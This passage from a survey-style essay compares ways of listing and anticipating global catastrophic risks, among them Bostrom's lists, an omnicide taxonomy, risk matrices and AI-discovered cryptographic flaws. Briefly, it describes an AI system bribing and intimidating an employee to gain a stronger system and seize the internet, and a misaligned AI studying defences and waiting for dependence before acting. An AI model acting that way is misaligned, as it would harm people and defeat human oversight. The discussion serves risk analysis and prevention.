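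Ord's figure is best read as a very rough judgement. On a scale of powers of ten, 1 in 30 is almost exactly halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird finds the figure surprisingly high and says that, if it is about right, donors and researchers should perhaps give more weight to broad measures, such as improving how institutions make decisions, relative to work on nuclear weapons or climate change. One reader replied that calling such estimates accurate or inaccurate is basically meaningless, because there are too few events to test them against.

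*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises the more fundamental objection that probabilities lose much of their meaning when people can't say what they are probabilities of. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. But nobody can list all the harms that might come from the most advanced AI.

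The probability of "an existential catastrophe from a cause that isn't on this list" depends on how the list is worded, even if the event itself is clear enough. A list from 2020 would predate the warning about mirror bacteria. If it included "engineered pandemics", the bacteria might still count as unforeseen, because they can infect people without spreading from person to person. They would not count as unforeseen if the list said "biological risk" instead. The danger is the same in both cases, so a figure for unforeseen risks means little without the exact list.

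### How well has the 2002 list held up?

Bostrom's list is old enough to compare with what researchers and governments worry about now. These are his "bangs", the sudden disasters that could cause extinction, in his rough order of probability:

| Rank in 2002 | Threat | Nearest of the eight domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | none |
| 2 | nuclear war | nuclear |
| 3 | humanity lives in a computer simulation, and somebody shuts it down | none |
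| 4 | badly programmed superintelligence | misaligned AI |
| 5 | genetically engineered biological agent | biological |
| 6 | accidental misuse of nanotechnology | none |
| 7 | something unforeseen | unknown threats |
| 8 | physics disasters | none |
| 9 | naturally occurring disease | biological |
| 10 | asteroid or comet impact | none |
| 11 | runaway global warming | none |

The top entry is now the most dated. Bostrom imagined robots the size of bacteria that could feed on living matter and copy themselves until they had destroyed the biosphere. Nobody has built anything like them, and none of the official lists described earlier has a category for them. But his reasons for worrying about them also apply to engineered pathogens. He thought the robots would be easier to build than to defend against, and that governments would struggle to control them because they would need no rare materials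 or large factories. Mirror bacteria would also resemble the robots in size, in copying themselves and in the damage they might do to ecosystems.

Bostrom's list was early to include threats from AI and biology. Besides superintelligence with faulty goals, he foresaw that AI could concentrate power. He also described a virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, much like the later "stealth" scenario. He cited an experiment in which Australian researchers tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The results soon appeared in a scientific journal.

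Bostrom's list has no entry for cyberattacks or damage to shared knowledge. He may have left them out deliberately, because he was listing direct causes of existential catastrophe and both of these dangers work mainly by causing or worsening other disasters. Even a carefully compiled list of direct causes will tend to miss such dangers.

This comparison makes the list look better than a real test would. No existential catastrophe has happened since 2002, so it shows only whether Bostrom anticipated later worries, which his own work helped to shape. It also shows that a broad heading can cover a threat without helping anyone foresee it. Mirror bacteria fit easily under "genetically engineered biological agent", but nobody reading those words in 2002 would have known to watch for research on mirror-image molecules.

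### Completing a list by logic

A logical division can cover cases that its creators never imagined. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses one to sort every way in which AI could lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. The first question in its decision tree is whether anybody intended to kill. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, it is classified by who had the intention: a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. Each case goes to the first branch that it fits, so no case can be in two branches.

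They tell a story for each branch:

- *Nobody intends to kill.* Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy. Solar panels for machines become more profitable than crops, so they replace farmland, and most people starve.
- *States.* Rival governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Small violations set off larger responses until almost everyone is dead.
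- *Institutions.* A robotics company, caught up in fighting between such companies and their governments, releases a deadly pathogen. It hopes to bargain with a vaccine that only its staff have, but the negotiations fail.
- *Individuals.* Terrorists use realistic simulations of the world to rehearse an attack on all of humanity until they have removed every weakness in the plan.
- *AI systems.* An AI system that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee of another company into giving it a more powerful system. The two systems take over the internet and eventually kill everyone.

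If a government killed everyone with a weapon that hasn't been invented yet, the case would go under states. Nobody has to predict the weapon to classify the case, but for the same reason the tree can't help anyone find the weapon in time. Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity must prevent all five kinds of omnicide to survive, and acknowledge that this is a tautology.

The order of the branches also affects the results. Suppose a government orders an AI weapon to destroy one city, and the weapon goes on to kill everyone. The rule puts this under states, because the government was the first to intend to kill, and states come before AI systems in the tree. If AI systems came first, the same event would count as omnicide by AI. Forecasters can use the tree to add up probabilities without counting anything twice, but a low figure for AI systems might only mean that they come last.

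The tree does separate cases that need different kinds of prevention. The threat of punishment might deter a company from releasing a pathogen, but it can't stop a famine that nobody is trying to cause. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no remedies, because any way of preventing omnicide gives power to somebody, and they consider who that should be a political question. The tree is complete only for killing. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and the tree would have no branch for a permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects alive.

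### Completing a list by combination

Avin and colleagues suggest searching more actively for threats that nobody has described yet. Their table of critical systems and spread mechanisms contains only eight familiar scenarios, so researchers can check whether neglected pairs of system and mechanism could lead to a catastrophe.

For example, someone considering computer worms and farming together could ask whether a worm could disable the same brand of irrigation controller in dozens of countries during the growing season, how long repairs would take, and how much food those countries store. Such questions can lead to a threat that nobody had listed, or rule one out.

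Seven groups of systems and three groups of spread mechanisms give only 21 broad pairs to examine. Adding the four levels at which prevention can fail, from individuals to relations between countries, gives 84 combinations. A research programme could cover that many, although each contains many different cases.

Avin and colleagues also made a second table for six protective measures, including asteroid deflection, nuclear disarmament and limits on the spread of risky technologies. Comparing the two tables shows where a known threat has no matching defence. The researchers propose keeping an up-to-date index of experts for each part of the scheme, so that a government facing an unfamiliar threat could quickly assemble the right team.

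A gap in a table of catastrophic risks may be an overlooked danger or an impossible one. Catastrophes don't follow a regular pattern like that of the chemical elements, which allowed nineteenth-century chemists to predict undiscovered elements from gaps in the periodic table. The table of risks also leaves out systems that people don't yet depend on. If hospitals, banks and ministries all came to rely on the same few AI models, the table would need a new row for those models. Avin and colleagues accept that even a complete search would not guarantee safety from "black swans", events that nobody expected.

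### Completing a list by description

Chin describes AI risks by their features, so that people can say something useful about a new risk before it has a name. There are seven dimensions, and Chin suggests safety measures for particular answers on each:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does somebody mean to do harm? | check who the customers are |
| Competency | Does the AI system succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | test for dangerous capabilities |
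| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause the harm? | monitor what AI agents do |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or several interacting? | map how the agents interact |
| Linearity | Is there a direct chain of causes, or do failures feed on one another? | analyse the whole system instead of its parts |
| Reach | Does the harm mainly affect those involved, or outsiders? | assess the effects on outsiders |
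| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | keep evaluating AI in real use |

There are 192 combinations, since "entity" has three possible answers and each of the others has two. Chin places only six risks among them. Someone who discovered a new danger from interacting AI agents could look up measures for harm that is unintentional, involves several agents and has no direct chain of causes, even if no existing domain seemed to fit.

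The dimensions don't always capture the differences that matter most. In Chin's analysis, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks differ only in whether people must be involved. Chin also says that AI-enabled surveillance, which could help create an authoritarian regime, has similar features to the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Yet vaccines and protective equipment, which would help against a virus, would do nothing about an authoritarian regime.

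Some of the answers are also debatable. Chin treats the harm from biological weapons as mainly affecting those directly involved, although a pandemic would kill people worldwide who had nothing to do with the attack. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that neither the dimensions nor the six risks are exhaustive.

### Four ways in which a discovery could be dangerous

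Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* concerns technologies that don't exist yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and so far they have had no reliable way to avoid drawing a black one.

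Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability to such technologies:

- *Type 1:* a technology makes mass destruction so easy that a few malicious people could devastate civilization. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from ordinary household materials.
- *Type 2a:* powerful actors can cause devastation and have a strong incentive to do it. This could happen if two nuclear powers could each destroy the other's weapons by striking first.
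- *Type 2b:* a great many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the total is devastating. An example would be a climate that warmed several times as much as ours does for the same emissions.
- *Type 0:* a technology has a hidden danger, so that people cause a catastrophe without realising it. This would have been the case if the first atomic bomb test had ignited the atmosphere.

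These types closely match the malicious, conflict, commons and unseen origins in *Defence in Depth*. Bostrom connects them more directly to how the world is governed. Better policing could help with type 1, and stronger international cooperation could help with types 2a and 2b. Neither would help much with type 0 unless somebody recognised the danger first.

The weakness of this approach is that governments might have to watch everyone all the time to protect the world from any possible type 1 technology, because nobody knows what to look for. Bostrom discusses such a system and recognises that it could lead to tyranny. A specific list of threats can protect freedom as well as lives, because a government that knows which materials a bomb needs can control those materials and leave most people alone.

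### Imagining disasters in detail

Carpenter and colleagues want to reduce the number of unimagined threats through systematic "dark speculation". One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance experts, working independently of the writers, then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Both groups repeat the process regularly.

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government gave them a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had occurred, so insurers who relied only on past claims would have had no basis for an estimate. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit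 of judging future risks only by past ones the "Lucretius problem".

A detailed scenario can also make a threat look less likely, because the writers have to explain each step and may find that one doesn't work. But Bostrom warned in 2002 of a "good-story bias", in which people overestimate dangers that would make exciting films and neglect dull ones. Keeping the insurers separate from the writers should help, though insurers can have the same bias. The teams also can't know how many threats they haven't imagined.

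### Why AI strains any fixed list

All these methods take time, which people might not have with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They expect "grand challenges" to arrive in quick succession, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, a race for resources in space, and digital beings whose interests may matter morally. The last two have no obvious place among the eight domains.

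The first atomic bomb came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and governments took another 23 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At ten times the speed, the bomb would have taken about eight months. If technology sped up tenfold and diplomacy didn't, the world would go through 230 years' worth of inventions in the 23 years it took to reach a treaty.

Faster progress could also concentrate the unforeseen risk into a few years. Suppose Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is right for a century of ordinary progress, and that the risk depends on the number of inventions rather than the number of years. If the same inventions arrived within ten years, the yearly risk would rise from about 0.03% to about 0.3%.

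Progress would probably speed up more in some fields than in others. AI can test a mathematical idea within minutes, but a drug trial still has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, and a new weapon may need a factory. AI could also help people find dangers and build defences sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems, so some preparation has to start now.

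### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Mathematics is one field where AI has already sped up discovery, and in 2026 this affected computer security. Encryption usually relies on problems that are easy to set but hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but takes far longer to work out the primes from the result. If somebody finds a shortcut, anything that relies on the problem becomes less secure.

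*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used Claude in July to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

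On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings. Each company had been testing models it had not released when it discovered, independently of the other, flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security partly depends. The flaws are mathematical, so they are not new: according to the companies, they "have always existed". The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

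Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called for a faster move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. According to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*, that move had been under way since around 2016. It began because of fears that quantum computers would break older methods. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency cited both quantum computing and the AI companies' disclosures.

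In some ways this was a familiar cyber risk. Someone who exploited the weaknesses could steal data or impersonate a bank, as hackers already do. The specialists who handle those attacks would deal with this risk too, and they already had a remedy.

In other ways it was unusual, because the danger was a piece of knowledge rather than an attack or a programmer's mistake. Two companies found it independently, which suggests that others could find it too. A software company can usually fix a faulty program with an update, but a flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method may force everyone who uses the method to replace it. New encryption also can't protect messages that a spy has already copied.

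This is probably best described as a known risk that arrived by a new route. The broad heading "cyber" covered it, but the timing in plans based on a particular hazard was wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their systems to the new methods in several years' time, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

The remedy was available partly through luck, because the replacement methods people had prepared against quantum computers happened not to share the weaknesses that AI found. This wasn't guaranteed, since AI weakened HAWK, which was also a defence against quantum computers. Using several methods based on different mathematics would offer some protection even if nobody could predict which would fail next, or why.

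### Starting from weaknesses instead

Some researchers would apply the same idea to society as a whole. Liu and colleagues' work on vulnerability was an early example. Later researchers have studied how the global economy and its technology create hazards, spread damage and make recovery harder. Supporters of this approach sometimes prefer to speak of one global catastrophic risk with many contributing causes, instead of a list of separate risks.

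They pay particular attention to three trends: countries depend more on one another, rely on fewer crops and suppliers, and need complicated technology to meet basic needs. These changes often help with small shocks, since a country with a poor harvest can import food, but they also allow a large shock to spread. The researchers Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare this to tying together a hundred ladders leaning against a wall, which makes each ladder less likely to fall but means that if one falls, they all do.

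Chin describes a small example of such a failure in finance. On 6 May 2010, one large sale set off a chain of sales by automated trading programs reacting to one another, which briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of US shares. There was no enemy and no single faulty part, so a list of hazards would have been little help. A rule that paused trading during a sudden fall could have helped whatever the cause.

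Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, tried to combine the two approaches for the UN's disaster office. They asked experts which hazards on a standard list of 302 could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. From 254 responses, they identified the ten hazards with the most agreement, including pandemics, nuclear winter, infrastructure failure and war between states. The experts also pointed out that AI and climate change were missing from the list.

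The ranking itself is weak evidence. All 26 people who answered the question about international armed conflict agreed that it could escalate, but the top ten also includes more surprising entries, such as harmful algal blooms. These can poison seafood and kill fish, but it isn't obvious how they could kill a tenth of humanity.

The more useful result is a set of ten features that the worst hazards tend to share. For example, they often grow exponentially, affect several continents, overwhelm emergency services, damage trust between countries, or come from new technology. Stauffer and colleagues expect unknown hazards to share many of these features, so governments could prepare for the features without knowing the hazards. They recommend looking for "circuit-breakers", measures that stop a disaster from growing, and want governments to plan for the worst cases as well as the most frequent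 ones.

The cryptographic weaknesses would have met several of these criteria, since they came from new technology, affected many countries and could have damaged trust. But Stauffer and colleagues derived the features from known hazards, and a new kind of threat might not share them. Gradual disempowerment, for instance, might never cause an emergency, so it might never overwhelm an emergency service.

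### Intelligent adversaries

General resilience works best against threats that don't respond to it, such as volcanic eruptions. An attacker might look for the one country that hasn't stored food. This is the main reason not to replace lists of threats entirely with work on weaknesses.

Suppose a society has three defences, which fail 10%, 10% and 50% of the time. A natural hazard that is equally likely to hit any of them gets through about 23% of the time. An attacker who knows about the weak defence chooses it and succeeds 50% of the time. If the society halves the failure rate of the two better defences, the natural hazard's chance falls to 20%, but the attacker's chance stays at 50%.

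A misaligned AI system more capable than any human would be an extreme case. It could study the stockpiles, backup systems and emergency plans, and choose a method they didn't cover. It could also wait until people depended on it to run those defenses. Chin therefore puts most of the measures against a sudden loss of control before anyone builds such a system. Developers might have to stop when models approach the ability to automate dangerous amounts of AI research. Chin puts most of the measures against a gradual loss of control later, in how society uses AI and looks after people who lose their jobs.

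Resilience still helps against less capable adversaries. Terrorists have limited money and time, so they may give up or make mistakes if the easiest targets are well protected. Resilience can also slow an AI system that isn't yet powerful enough to overcome every defence, which gives people more time to notice what it is doing. Repairing the weakest defence helps against both attacks and accidents, and doesn't require guessing which will come first.
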